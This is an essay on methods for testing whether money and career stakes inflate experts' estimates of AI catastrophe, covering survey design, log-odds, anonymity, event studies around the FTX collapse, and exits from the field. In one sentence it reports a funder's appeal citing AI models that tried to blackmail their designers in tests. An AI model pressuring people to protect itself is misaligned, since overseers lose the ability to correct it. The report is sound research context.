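The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as an AI-caused event in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The median expert gives this a 0.08% chance by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and a 10% chance by 2100 if progress is rapid.

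The highest of these figures is 125 times the lowest, though they came from the same panel in the same few weeks, so a writer can make experts look calm or alarmed by choosing which figure to quote. None of them is comparable with AI Impacts' 5%, because a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity is not extinction, and a permanent loss of human control might kill nobody. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites a figure from the forecasting site Metaculus that isn't comparable either, despite looking similar. In March 2026, Metaculus users put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, but only about 3 points of that came from AI.

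Even specialists read the same question differently. For *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (2021), Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, asked people at leading AI safety groups how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. One person answered 50% but added that on the most plausible narrow reading the figure would be more like 15%. That difference of about 35 points between two readings of one question is larger than the effect most critics attribute to money.

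Surveys can differ in several ways at once, which makes their results hard to compare. Before a public event at Harvard, organisers gave the audience an adapted version of the first AI Impacts question. The median answer fell in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% for AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) lists several possible reasons: the audience had chosen to attend, it was a different population, the question had an extra phrase, people picked a range instead of typing a number, and more than two years had passed between the surveys. All are plausible, and the data can't separate them. A tester who wants to compare people with and without a stake should ask both groups identical questions in the same month.

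### Medians, means and log-odds

The mean answer to the first AI Impacts question is three times the median, although both describe the same 1,321 people. Suppose ten people answered 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80%. Their median would be 5%, but their mean would be 16.4% because the two highest answers make up nearly three-quarters of the total. A critic who compares the mean for AI safety staff with the median for superforecasters can therefore find a threefold gap even if the two groups have identical beliefs.

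The choice between mean and median also affects which biases a test can detect. If money pushed only the two highest of ten estimates from 20% and 40% to 40% and 80%, the mean would rise by six percentage points and the median would not change. A tester should report both and say beforehand which one they will use to decide the question.

Percentages cause another problem, which is that equal steps in percentage points are not equal changes of mind. Going from 0.1% to 1% is a large revision, but going from 50% to 50.9% is almost nothing. The usual remedy is to convert each probability *p* to log-odds:

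$$\text{log-odds}(p) = \log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With base-10 logarithms, each step of 1 means a tenfold change in the odds. Statistical software normally uses natural logarithms, which only multiply every value by about 2.3. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists published estimates from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, all of which the scale can represent.

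| Probability | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −4.0 | −3.0 | −2.0 | −1.3 | −1.0 | 0 | +1.0 | +3.0 |

This scale suits the purpose because it matches how evidence works. Multiplying odds by a likelihood ratio becomes simple addition:

$$\text{log-odds after} = \text{log-odds before} + \log_{10}(\text{likelihood ratio})$$

The same evidence should therefore move everyone who weighs it equally by the same distance in log-odds, wherever they began. Suppose a new AI model gives evidence of danger with a likelihood ratio of 10. A sceptic at 0.1% should move to about 1%, and a worried researcher at 50% should move to about 91%. Both have moved by exactly 1 in base-10 log-odds, but the researcher has moved more than 45 times as far in percentage points, which a careless tester might attribute to her salary.

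On the log-odds scale, 0% and 100% become infinite. Someone who types 0 might mean 0.4%, which is −2.4 in log-odds, or one in a billion, which is −9. If many respondents type 0, the average depends heavily on the value the tester substitutes for it. Medians mostly avoid this problem, because a very low answer affects the median the same way however low it is. Letting people answer "1 in X" also helps, as long as everyone gets the same format.

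### A vote share reported as a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute made a subtler mistake with one of its LEAP questions in 2025. It gave panellists descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. The institute reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

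But panellists had predicted what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the closest match to reality, not how likely each scenario was. These can differ widely, just as a candidate expected to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning. A panellist might be almost certain that progress will be moderate and still answer 23% for the rapid scenario, because she expects 23% of her colleagues to overrate the progress and choose it.

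A reader pointed this out in November 2025, another wrote up the error in detail, and the institute corrected its report. The report now states that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say that the world most closely matches the rapid scenario. The institute also dropped the suggestion that this scenario would come true as described, since it only has to be the best match of the three.

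It makes sense to ask the question that way, because there is no official ruling on whether AI progress was "rapid" and a later vote gives forecasts a result to be checked against. But a tester who compared the original 23% with direct probabilities from AI company staff would have been comparing a forecast of votes with a forecast of events. It is worth reading the exact question before using any published figure, even one from a careful institute.

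### Who pays for the questions

Grace and colleagues name Open Philanthropy as the funder of the 2023 survey. AI Impacts has also received money from Effective Altruism Funds, and the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of the failed cryptocurrency exchange, gave it a grant to rerun the survey.

Scientific American interviewed researchers who disliked the result. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer them. He thought many were written from the perspective of people who already fear extinction, and he objected to having to assume that machines better than people at everything will exist. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions did not specify how extinction would happen. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face pointed out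 that the six venues did not include the main conferences on AI ethics. She also suspected that busy senior people ignore such emails, which would leave a more junior sample.

Grace replies in the methodology FAQ that the survey team has little reason to please funders, because money for this kind of work has been easy to find. She adds that much of the money goes to respondents, and that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing bias if the aim were to introduce it. In 2022 she tried invitations with various logos, including MIRI's and Oxford's, and saw no systematic difference in response rates. Half of the respondents also saw questions about everyday dangers such as misinformation before any mention of extinction.

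The payments to respondents are a good argument against deliberate rigging. The argument from easy funding is weaker, since funders may give freely because earlier waves produced results they found useful. An honest person who worries about extinction will still tend to write questions about it. The budget doesn't rule out this tendency, which is closer to motivated belief than to strategic reporting.

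An experiment could test whether surveyors' views affect the risk estimates they collect. AI Impacts could invite a critic such as Dietterich to write his own questionnaire about catastrophic risk, then assign respondents to one of the two versions at random. The difference between the median answers would measure how much the surveyors' views matter. The same check would suit other sponsored polls, including any paid for by AI investors. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), for example, a majority of national security experts saw the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe as at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported that survey.

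### Anonymous and signed answers

The obvious way to look for strategic reporting is to let people answer anonymously. Bensinger's survey is the closest to such a test among people who work on AI risk. He approached about 117 people at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a few academic centres, and removed the names before publishing the 44 replies. The median estimate was 20% for the chance that too little technical safety research would drastically reduce the future's value, and 30% for the chance that AI systems not doing what their deployers intended would do so.

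If safety researchers exaggerated in public, Bensinger's results should have been lower than the estimates they had given openly. One commenter, who kept a database of published estimates, found that the results were instead about the fourth highest of some fifteen. The commenter suspected that people understate their estimates in public to avoid sounding like cranks, and admitted having done so unintentionally in conversation. Others in the discussion added that researchers might keep quiet to avoid causing a panic.

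This is some evidence against strategic exaggeration, but not much. The commenter also noted that three other anonymous surveys had produced lower estimates than Bensinger's. One of them, from about the same time, went to many of the same organisations and found a median of 10% for existential catastrophe from AI. But the two surveys asked different questions in different formats. That survey offered a menu with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, while Bensinger gave respondents a blank to fill in. MIRI staff, who are unusually pessimistic, made up 5 of the 27 people who gave him an affiliation and 1 of 43 in the other survey. Because of these differences, comparing the surveys can't isolate any effect of anonymity.

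The answers also weren't fully private, because Bensinger saw the names. Respondents knew that he worked at MIRI and considered the risk high, and he warned that some may have given higher numbers for that reason. A grant recipient might worry more about a well-connected colleague's opinion than about the public's.

A better design would ask a single list of people a single question. An outside firm would tell a random half that it will publish their answers with their names and employers, and promise the other half anonymity. The named half should give higher estimates if people exaggerate for money, and lower ones if they fear sounding like cranks. The firm should record how many people refuse in each half, because those who object to being named may be the ones whose private estimates differ from what they say publicly. A February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders, for example, published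 results only from the 59 who consented to sharing them. Nobody seems to have run this experiment on AI risk.

In a field this small, an employer and a job title may be enough to identify someone, so promises of anonymity may not convince. Survey researchers have a trick for this. Each person privately rolls a die before answering whether their estimate is above 10%. On a 1 they must say yes, on a 6 they must say no, and otherwise they tell the truth. No single "yes" reveals anything, but the tester can still recover the honest share:

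$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{observed share} - 1/6}{4/6}$$

If 40% say yes, the true share is about 35%. The method needs more than twice as many respondents for the same precision, which is a serious drawback when the whole population may be a few thousand.

### Paying for accuracy

Economists often pay people in a way that rewards them for reporting their beliefs honestly. A common scheme gives a forecaster up to $100 and deducts more the further her probability was from the outcome, with the deductions set so that she earns the most on average by stating her real belief. This doesn't work for extinction, because nobody would be alive to receive the payment if it happened.

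Suppose a researcher who states a probability *q* of human extinction is paid $100 × (1 − *q*²) if humanity survives. If she believes the risk is 20%, she gets $96 for saying so and $100 for saying 0%. If humanity dies out, she gets nothing either way, so 0% is the best answer whatever she believes. A tester who paid for accuracy this way would see estimates fall and might conclude that people had been exaggerating, when in fact the payments gave them a reason to understate.

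Forecasters can be paid for accuracy on questions about lesser disasters, because people will be around to score the answers. In the LEAP survey of mid-2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave a slightly higher chance, 70%. Such questions can show who has good judgement about AI, but a person could do well on them and still be very wrong about whether a disaster would spread to everyone.

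Another scheme pays people for predicting what their peers will say, and testers can score these predictions within weeks. The scheme rewards knowledge of the field's opinions, so if everyone in the field exaggerated, people would earn the most by predicting the exaggerated estimates.

A bet on the end of the world can pay the pessimist first, since he couldn't collect after winning. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by the start of 2030. The risk at which Yudkowsky should accept depends on what he could do with the money in the meantime. If he could earn nothing above inflation, he should accept only if he puts the risk above 50%. If he could earn 4% a year after inflation, $100 would grow to about $167 in thirteen years, and the bet would be worth taking at any risk above about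 17%. Someone who would otherwise borrow at 10% should take it even if he thinks the risk is zero. Bets like this show that a person is willing to back an alarming view with money, but working out the probability he assigns requires knowing his finances.

### What people do with their own money

People's private behavior is harder to fake than their survey answers. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) used it to test whether bankers had known that the housing market was about to crash. They searched public records for the personal home purchases and sales of 400 mid-level managers who worked with mortgage-backed securities, drawn from the guest list of a 2006 industry conference. They compared these managers with equity analysts and lawyers, who also earned well but had no special knowledge of housing.

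During the boom, the managers were more likely than the comparison groups to buy a second home or move to a more expensive one, and their properties then performed worse. If they had secretly expected a crash, they should have sold their homes or at least avoided buying more, but they did neither. They appear to have believed what they were selling. This is strong evidence against strategic reporting, but it doesn't show whether their bonuses had distorted their beliefs or whether optimists had gone into the business in the first place.

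The equivalent test for AI would compare the pension contributions of AI safety staff with those of people of the same age and income at other nonprofits. Someone who really expects a catastrophe within ten years has less reason to save for retirement. But a 10% risk over ten years is about 1% a year, which would affect a savings plan about as much as a one-point change in interest rates. A 50% risk over ten years is nearly 7% a year, which should be visible in their contributions. The test therefore works only for people who think a catastrophe is both likely and soon.

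Emptying a pension account is stronger evidence of sincere concern about AI risk than continuing to contribute is of insincerity. A researcher who has emptied her account almost certainly means what she says. One who keeps paying in may be equally sincere, since savings matter only if she survives, and she would rather not be poor if she does. She may also expect AI to take her job, which is a reason to save more. Employees who give away part of their income, as many effective altruists do, would complicate the comparison further.

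Many kinds of behaviour don't reveal whether someone expects an AI disaster. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a 2025 YouGov poll in which 53% of American adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and raises the question of why they keep using chatbots. But one person giving up chatbots would not make extinction less likely. A useful test needs a decision in which the best choice depends on whether the person expects the disaster. No published study appears to have used such a test with people who work on AI safety, or with AI executives who publicly give low estimates.

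The second model from finance compares two statements by the same person. In *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?*, Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2014) studied stock analysts, who publish both a recommendation, such as "buy", and a forecast of the company's earnings. Small investors tend to follow the recommendation, while large institutions pay more attention to the forecast. A sincere optimist should be too positive in both. An analyst who wants small investors to buy, without annoying large ones, would be too positive only in the recommendation. Keeping the forecast modest would also please the company's managers, who like forecasts they can beat.

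Analysts whose employers had underwritten a company's shares, and so had a reason to promote them, gave more favourable recommendations than other analysts but *less* optimistic earnings forecasts. That combination is hard to explain as sincere enthusiasm. Comparing the two kinds of report detects strategic reporting even when nobody knows the truth about the stock, which makes the method attractive for studying AI risk, where the truth may not be known for decades.

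AI safety organisations also address different audiences. A tester could collect fundraising appeals and technical forecasts by the same author, written within a few months of each other, about the same event and deadline. Coders who don't know where the author works would extract the probabilities and convert them to log-odds. If authors exaggerate strategically, the appeals should be more alarming than the forecasts, and the gap should be widest for people who depend most on donations. If their beliefs are motivated, the numbers should be high in both. Nobody seems to have made this comparison either, and the hard part would be finding enough matched pairs, because few fundraising letters contain a probability.

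People at AI companies may instead express less concern in public than in private. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces Coxon's statement that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. This is one former employee's account of conversations that nobody else can check. A tester could examine it with the same method, first predicting a gap in the opposite direction from the fundraisers', then comparing what executives tell journalists with what they write in an anonymous survey.

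## Do estimates rise and fall with funding?

If money inflates AI risk estimates, people who gain funding should raise their estimates more than similar people who don't, and people who lose it should lower theirs. Testing this requires knowing who received how much, and when. The records show that AI safety funding has grown enormously since 2017, but they don't reliably show how it changed from one year to the next.

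### The funding record

Most of the figures up to 2023 come from *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, last updated in January 2025. The range for 2024 is calculated from Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), which puts climate philanthropy at $9 billion to $15 billion a year, about 20 times the philanthropic money for AI safety. The figures for 2025 and 2026 come from a tally of funders compiled in mid-2026. Its figure for 2026, $1 billion, matches the funder's own forecast in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment appeal from spring 2026.

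| Year | Amount | What it covers | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $9 million | The whole field's spending | Rough estimate |
| 2019 | $40 million | Effective altruist spending worldwide | Fair, based on a grant database |
| 2020 | $10–50 million | Spending to reduce AI risk | A wide range from one author |
| 2023 | $46 million | Open Philanthropy only | Good for published grants |
| 2023 | About $80 million | Open Philanthropy, Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, and the Long-Term Future Fund | Fair, with a little double counting |
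| 2024 | $450–750 million | All philanthropy for AI safety and security | Very rough |
| 2025 | $400 million | Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy's new name) only | Fair, but leaves out unpublished grants |
| 2026 | $1 billion | Coefficient Giving's AI grants from its main donor | A forecast |

Most of the apparent jump in funding between 2023 and 2024, which is at least fivefold, probably comes from a change in coverage. The $80 million for 2023 covers only three donors' funding for work on risks from very advanced AI, while the 2024 range covers every donor and a broader field.

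Counts that cover the same categories each year are better evidence of growth. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team made about $40 million of grants in 2024 and more than $140 million in 2025. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that, across all its causes, the organisation had given more than twice as much by late August 2026 as in all of 2025.

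Multi-year grants cause a different problem. In 2021 Open Philanthropy gave $11 million over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group in Berkeley. A database that records the whole sum in 2021 shows a sharp rise and then a sharp fall, although the centre could spend $2.2 million a year. If its staff skew their estimates to please a donor, they have more reason to do so as renewal approaches than in the year after the award. A tester should therefore record each grant's end date as well as its start date.

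Some grants appear in the databases late, and others never do. At one point Coefficient Giving's public records seemed to lack as much as half of its 2025 spending on global catastrophic risks. Grant databases also leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates this at about $32 million a year for four companies, with a range of $19 million to $54 million, based on guesses about how many people each team employed. Nor do the databases record the stake those employees have in their company's share price.

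Changing which donors are counted can even reverse a funding trend. One analyst added up grants from effective altruist funders and reported a steady decline since 2022, then withdrew the conclusion after readers supplied figures from more donors. A projection made in July 2023 estimated that the main funders would give about 30% less to AI safety that year than in 2022, but others thought it underestimated Open Philanthropy's spending. So it is unclear how much the field's total funding fell after FTX failed, though FTX's own grantees certainly lost money.

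Total funding is a poor measure of what one person stands to gain. Open Philanthropy's median AI safety grant was about $257,000 and its average was $1.67 million, so a few very large grants make up most of the money. One such grant can double a year's total without affecting most people in the field. A tester should measure each person's exposure directly, for example by the share of their salary that came from a given donor in the year before the change in funding.

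### Sudden changes in funding

AI improved while AI safety funding grew, so a slow rise in both funding and risk estimates is weak evidence that funding drives the estimates. A test needs a sudden change in funding caused by something other than AI.

The cryptocurrency boom of 2021 supplied one, because the price of cryptocurrency had almost nothing to do with how dangerous AI looked. An anonymous donor gave MIRI $15.6 million, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it another $4 million. The Future of Life Institute received cryptocurrency worth $665 million, about eight times what the three funds in the table gave to AI safety in 2023.

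But these gifts may have weakened the incentive to exaggerate. An organisation with enough money for years of spending depends less on its next donor, so a director who had been overstating the risk to raise money would have less reason to continue. Strategic reporting therefore predicts that estimates at MIRI and the Future of Life Institute should have fallen after 2021, or at least risen more slowly than elsewhere. Yudkowsky's growing pessimism in the early 2020s doesn't fit that prediction, but he is only one person, and AI advanced quickly in the same period.

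The FTX Future Fund is a better candidate because its funding started and stopped within a year. The fund launched in February 2022 and had given about $20 million to AI safety by June and about $32 million by August, while Open Philanthropy gave $46 million in all of 2023. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, the fund closed, and many recipients had to return money they had received after 11 August. The collapse was caused by fraud at a cryptocurrency exchange, so it was not evidence about AI.

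### Running an event study

An event study compares the same people's estimates before and after a shock. For the FTX collapse, the tester would start by writing down whether she expects the loss of funding to raise or lower estimates. Under the simplest version of the incentive hypothesis, recipients who lost their funder should lower their estimates. However, most of them still worked in AI safety and had to apply to other donors, so they kept their stake in the field and the drop might be small.

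Next she chooses whom to compare. The exposed group could be everyone who got at least half of their salary from the Future Fund. An archived copy of the fund's grant database lists the organisations and individuals it paid. The comparison group could be people who did similar work with Open Philanthropy funding and held similar views in the summer of 2022. AI researchers in general would make a poor comparison group because they differ from grantees in too many other ways.

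The bankruptcy also created a sharper comparison among the fund's own grantees. Someone paid in late July 2022 could usually keep the money, while someone paid in late August might have to give it back. The same fund had chosen both, and neither could have known that the date would matter. If the two groups held similar views that summer and diverged afterwards, the loss of money is a likely cause. Few people received grants close to the cut-off, however, which limits the comparison.

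She needs a window of months to test for strategic reporting and one of years to test for motivated belief. She also needs at least two estimates from before the collapse, to check whether the two groups had been moving together. If the exposed group was already becoming more worried in early 2022, a gap in 2023 may only continue that trend.

The study should use answers to a single question as its outcome, expressed in log-odds. Anyone who extracts numbers from old essays and interviews shouldn't know who lost funding.

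A researcher can test the design by repeating the calculation for a date when funding didn't change, such as 11 May 2022, and for a risk unrelated to the grants, such as nuclear war. If the groups diverge just as much in either case, something other than AI safety funding separates them.

She should also calculate how many people she needs. Suppose individual changes between two surveys have a standard deviation of 0.4 in base-10 log-odds (an invented figure). To have an 80% chance of detecting an extra shift of 0.15, which would take someone from 10% to 13.6%, she needs about 110 people in each group. The Future Fund may not have supported that many full-time AI safety researchers. A study of 20 people could detect only a very large effect, so finding none would not show that funding has no influence on the field's estimates.

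### Nineteen days before ChatGPT

The FTX collapse is a nearly ideal test, since it should have lowered estimates only if money drives them. But OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 19 days after the bankruptcy filing. Millions of people soon had new evidence about what AI could do, and many of them became more worried.

This makes the simple comparison much less informative. Without ChatGPT, a tester might give a rise in grantees' estimates a probability of 0.15 if money drives the estimates and 0.5 if evidence does, as in the earlier example of falling funding. With ChatGPT, a rise becomes likely under both explanations, perhaps 0.6 and 0.8, so the likelihood ratio goes from 0.3 to 0.75. After seeing a rise, a reader who started at even odds would now give the incentive explanation a 43% chance instead of 23%.

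Using only the 19 days in between doesn't solve the problem either, because a motivated belief would hardly change in under three weeks, and a strategic reporter might not have written a grant application in that time. Some people felt the shortage much later. One researcher wrote in July 2023 that, within the previous month or two, funders of alignment research had gone from lacking good projects to lacking money. By then OpenAI had also released GPT-4.

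Comparing two groups that both saw ChatGPT helps only if they would have reacted to it in the same way. People paid before the August cut-off and people paid after it probably would have. AI safety researchers and ordinary academics might not have, because many safety researchers had been watching language models for years and found ChatGPT less surprising.

Estimates exist from before and after the collapse, but few come from people who depended on AI safety grants. AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in the summer of 2022 and again in October 2023. The median chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome was 5% both times, as it had been in 2016. Because few of these researchers depended on the grants, they can serve as a comparison group, but the surveys lack a group of grant-dependent people to compare them with. Many people also answer in round numbers such as 5% or 10%, so the median can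 stay the same while opinions shift.

The tournament behind the low superforecaster estimates ran from June to October 2022 and ended before FTX failed. A 2023 study of concerned and sceptical forecasters began after both the collapse and the release of ChatGPT. None of these studies tracked Future Fund grantees both before and after November 2022. A tester would have to reconstruct their views from essays, interviews, grant applications and forecasting sites that keep dated predictions. Asking people today what they believed in 2022 would be much less reliable, because they know what has happened since.

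### How the choice of scale decides the result

Suppose a tester did find matching estimates for two groups. A difference-in-differences calculation takes the change in the funded group and subtracts the change in the unfunded group over the same period:

$$\text{effect of funding} = (F_{\text{after}} - F_{\text{before}}) - (U_{\text{after}} - U_{\text{before}})$$

*F* and *U* are the average estimates of the funded and unfunded groups. Subtracting the unfunded group's change removes the effect of anything that moved both groups equally, such as a new AI model. The numbers in the next table are invented. The log-odds use natural logarithms.

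| | Before | After | Change in percentage points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funded people | 20% | 26% | +6 | +0.34 |
| Unfunded people | 5% | 7% | +2 | +0.36 |
| Difference | | | +4 | −0.02 |

Funded people moved three times as far as unfunded people in percentage points, so a critic could claim that money had added four points to their estimates. In log-odds, the two groups moved almost equally, and unfunded people moved slightly more. Both calculations are correct, but they rely on different expectations of how the groups would move if funding had no effect.

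The percentage-point calculation assumes that without the money both groups would have risen by two points. That would be strange if they had all seen the same news. The unfunded group's odds rose by a factor of 1.43, as they would if its members had seen evidence with that likelihood ratio. The same evidence would raise an estimate of 20% to 26.3%. The funded group reached 26%, so none of its rise is left to attribute to the money.

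If the funded group had reached 32% instead, its log-odds would have risen by 0.63. The difference between the groups would then be 0.27, and the funded group would be almost six points above the level expected from the news alone. That result would support the incentive explanation on either scale.

Log-odds suit this test better because the rival explanation is that evidence drives the estimates, but a tester should still commit to the scale in advance. With real data, the tester should also convert each person's estimate to log-odds before averaging, since converting the group averages can give a different result.

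No choice of scale can fix a bad comparison, however. If funded people follow AI news more closely, their estimates may rise faster after an alarming release even if their salaries have no effect. Earlier surveys can help check whether the funded group's estimates also moved further than the other group's after past releases that brought no new money. If they did, the tester should subtract that usual difference from the new one.

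### When worry brings in the money

Higher risk estimates can lead to more funding, as well as the reverse. In its October 2025 appeal for more donors, Coefficient Giving cited new evidence of danger, including that GPT-5 had reached OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical misuse and that other models had tried to blackmail their designers in tests. It also said that AI progress had increased political interest in the subject and drawn in more qualified researchers, which created more projects worth funding.

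The spring 2026 recruitment appeal follows the same logic. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* opens with Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that could find and exploit serious flaws in every major operating system. It then describes employees at leading AI companies who expect AI to automate AI research within a year or two, and gives the faster pace as a reason to spend faster. In both appeals, news about AI makes donors more worried, which leads them to make grants.

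Whether estimates or funding rose first doesn't reliably show which caused the other, because people often know about money long before they receive it. When the Future Fund appeared in 2022, some people reportedly quit their jobs to start AI safety organisations, and then had to compete for much scarcer grants. Someone planning such a move already has a stake in the risk being high, so her estimate could rise in March because of a grant she hopes to get in September.

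A tester should therefore date a funding change from the day people could first have expected it. For a single grant, this might be the day a funder invited an application. The tester should also look for funding changes that AI news did not cause. Coefficient Giving's main donor made his fortune from Facebook shares, whose price in the 2010s reflected advertising revenue far more than the dangers of AI. A fall in the share price during those years would make a reasonable test if it forced cuts in grants. A fall today would be less useful because Facebook's owner, Meta, is now a major AI developer.

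The timing of funding also varies because there are too few people to assess grants. According to the recruitment appeal, hiring one fewer grantmaker usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year, and some good organisations have to wait for a renewal or an expansion. Whether a nonprofit gets an answer in March or November may depend on which grantmaker is free. A researcher with access to the queue of applications could compare the risk estimates of equally promising applicants funded early with those of applicants funded late. Coefficient Giving could make this an experiment by handling similar renewals in random order.

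### What the 2025–26 surge could show

The current surge in funding is much larger than the FTX episode, and much of the money has not arrived. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, from March 2026, valued those pledges at $37.8 billion when the company was worth $380 billion. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, which raised the value of the pledges to $112 billion, as Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall that has nonprofits*. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027.

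People in effective altruism were publicly discussing these gifts by early December 2025, well over a year before most of the shares can change hands. A test that covers only the period from spring 2027 onward could therefore miss the whole effect. A rough index of expected money would avoid this problem. It multiplies the value of the pledges by the chance that the owners could soon sell. In spring 2026, a prediction market put the chance of a stock listing within a year at about 75%, which gives an index of roughly $28 billion. By the day of the listing, the index had quadrupled to $112 billion. The pledges are not legally binding, and much of the money may go to global health or animal welfare, so the index is a better guide to when expectations changed than to how much AI safety will receive.

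The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, presents similar problems. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the foundation gave away only about $41 million in 2025. By December 2026 it had approved $1 billion of grants in eight months but paid out only several hundred million, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the same tax filing. Only part of this funding concerns AI risk. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* describes more than $130 million of planned grants under a programme that also covers pandemics, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. Counting the foundation's whole budget as AI safety funding would therefore greatly overstate the incentive.

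It is also unclear how the new money would affect estimates. Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, reports concern that donors from the AI industry will avoid groups that threaten the industry's interests. It expects little of the money to reach MIRI or PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development. If that is right, a nonprofit that hopes for Anthropic money has a reason to treat the danger as serious but manageable. The incentive explanation then predicts that its staff will give estimates closer to the middle of the range.

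The nonprofits already differ in whose money they accept. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it refuses money from AI companies and their executives, and usually applies even tighter limits. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large AI companies. Comparing similar staff at organisations with strict and loose rules would show whether access to the money matters. But METR's employees have friends at AI companies and could go to work for one, so they still have some incentive. An organisation that turns down money may also attract unusually independent people, so the tester should compare changes in each group's estimates rather than the estimates themselves.

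The growth in funding over the past two years is weak evidence for either side, because funding and risk estimates could have risen for the same reason. Anthropic's shares become more valuable when its models improve, and better models may also make catastrophe look more likely.

A fall in the share price would be a more useful test if its cause lay outside AI. Pollard mentions high borrowing costs among the causes of the sector's recent volatility. If a rise in interest rates halved Anthropic's value, the founders' pledges would lose $56 billion, but nobody would have learned anything new about whether AI is dangerous. If organisations that rely on this money then changed their estimates while similar organisations that don't rely on it did not, evidence about AI would be a poor explanation for the difference. A slump caused by disappointing AI models would not work as a test, because slower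 progress is a good reason to worry less.

This test needs estimates from before the slump, and nobody collected those from the people hit by the FTX collapse. The Forecasting Research Institute already asks the same panel of experts about AI at regular intervals, and their revisions in 2025 and 2026 could provide a baseline. To use it, the institute would have to ask each panellist who pays their salary, what shares they hold and which donors they expect to approach. It should ask before the spring of 2027, because afterwards people may change their account of what they expected to match what they received. It should also add more nonprofit staff to the panel, since a general panel of AI experts may contain only a handful of people who depend on these donors.

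## Do estimates fall when people leave the field?

If a personal stake keeps someone's estimate high, the estimate should fall once the stake is gone, though perhaps slowly. A safety researcher who quits to teach physics, for example, no longer has a career that depends on the danger being real. Resignations don't settle the matter, though people on both sides cite them as if they did, because hardly anyone who resigned left a dated estimate, and people rarely change jobs for reasons unrelated to their opinions.

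### What an exit does to a stake

For this test, an exit is any event that removes a person's stake or replaces it with a different one. The predictions below assume that safety funders reward high estimates and AI companies reward low ones.

| Exit | Change in the stake | Predicted change in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A safety researcher takes an unrelated job | Her pay no longer depends on the risk, but her friendships and reputation may | Falls, quickly if she was reporting strategically, slowly if her belief was motivated |
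| She joins an AI company to build products | She loses one stake and gains the opposite one | Falls furthest |
| She joins an AI company's safety team | Her job still depends on the danger, while her shares depend on AI selling well | Unclear, so the tester must choose in advance |
| She retires | Her pay stops mattering, but her reputation still does | Falls a little |
| She loses a grant and looks for another | She needs the next donor more than before | Stays up or rises |
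| An employee leaves an AI company to warn about AI | He gives up a stake in low risk and may gain one in high risk | Rises |

A study that averaged these together could miss large effects, because some raise estimates and others lower them. As with grants, the measurement period should start when a person first expects the change, usually when she begins looking for another job.

### The same person, the same question

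The tester asks one person the same question at least twice before that person leaves the field and for several years afterwards, as in the FTX event study.

Here is an invented leaver, with log-odds in base 10:

| | Two years before exit | At exit | One year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 30% | 22% | 20% |
| Log-odds | −0.37 | −0.55 | −0.60 |

About four-fifths of the fall in her estimate came while she still drew the salary. It fell by 0.09 per year before she left and by 0.05 in the year after. If the salary had been keeping her estimate high, the steepest fall should have come after the salary stopped. More likely, she left because she had stopped believing in the danger.

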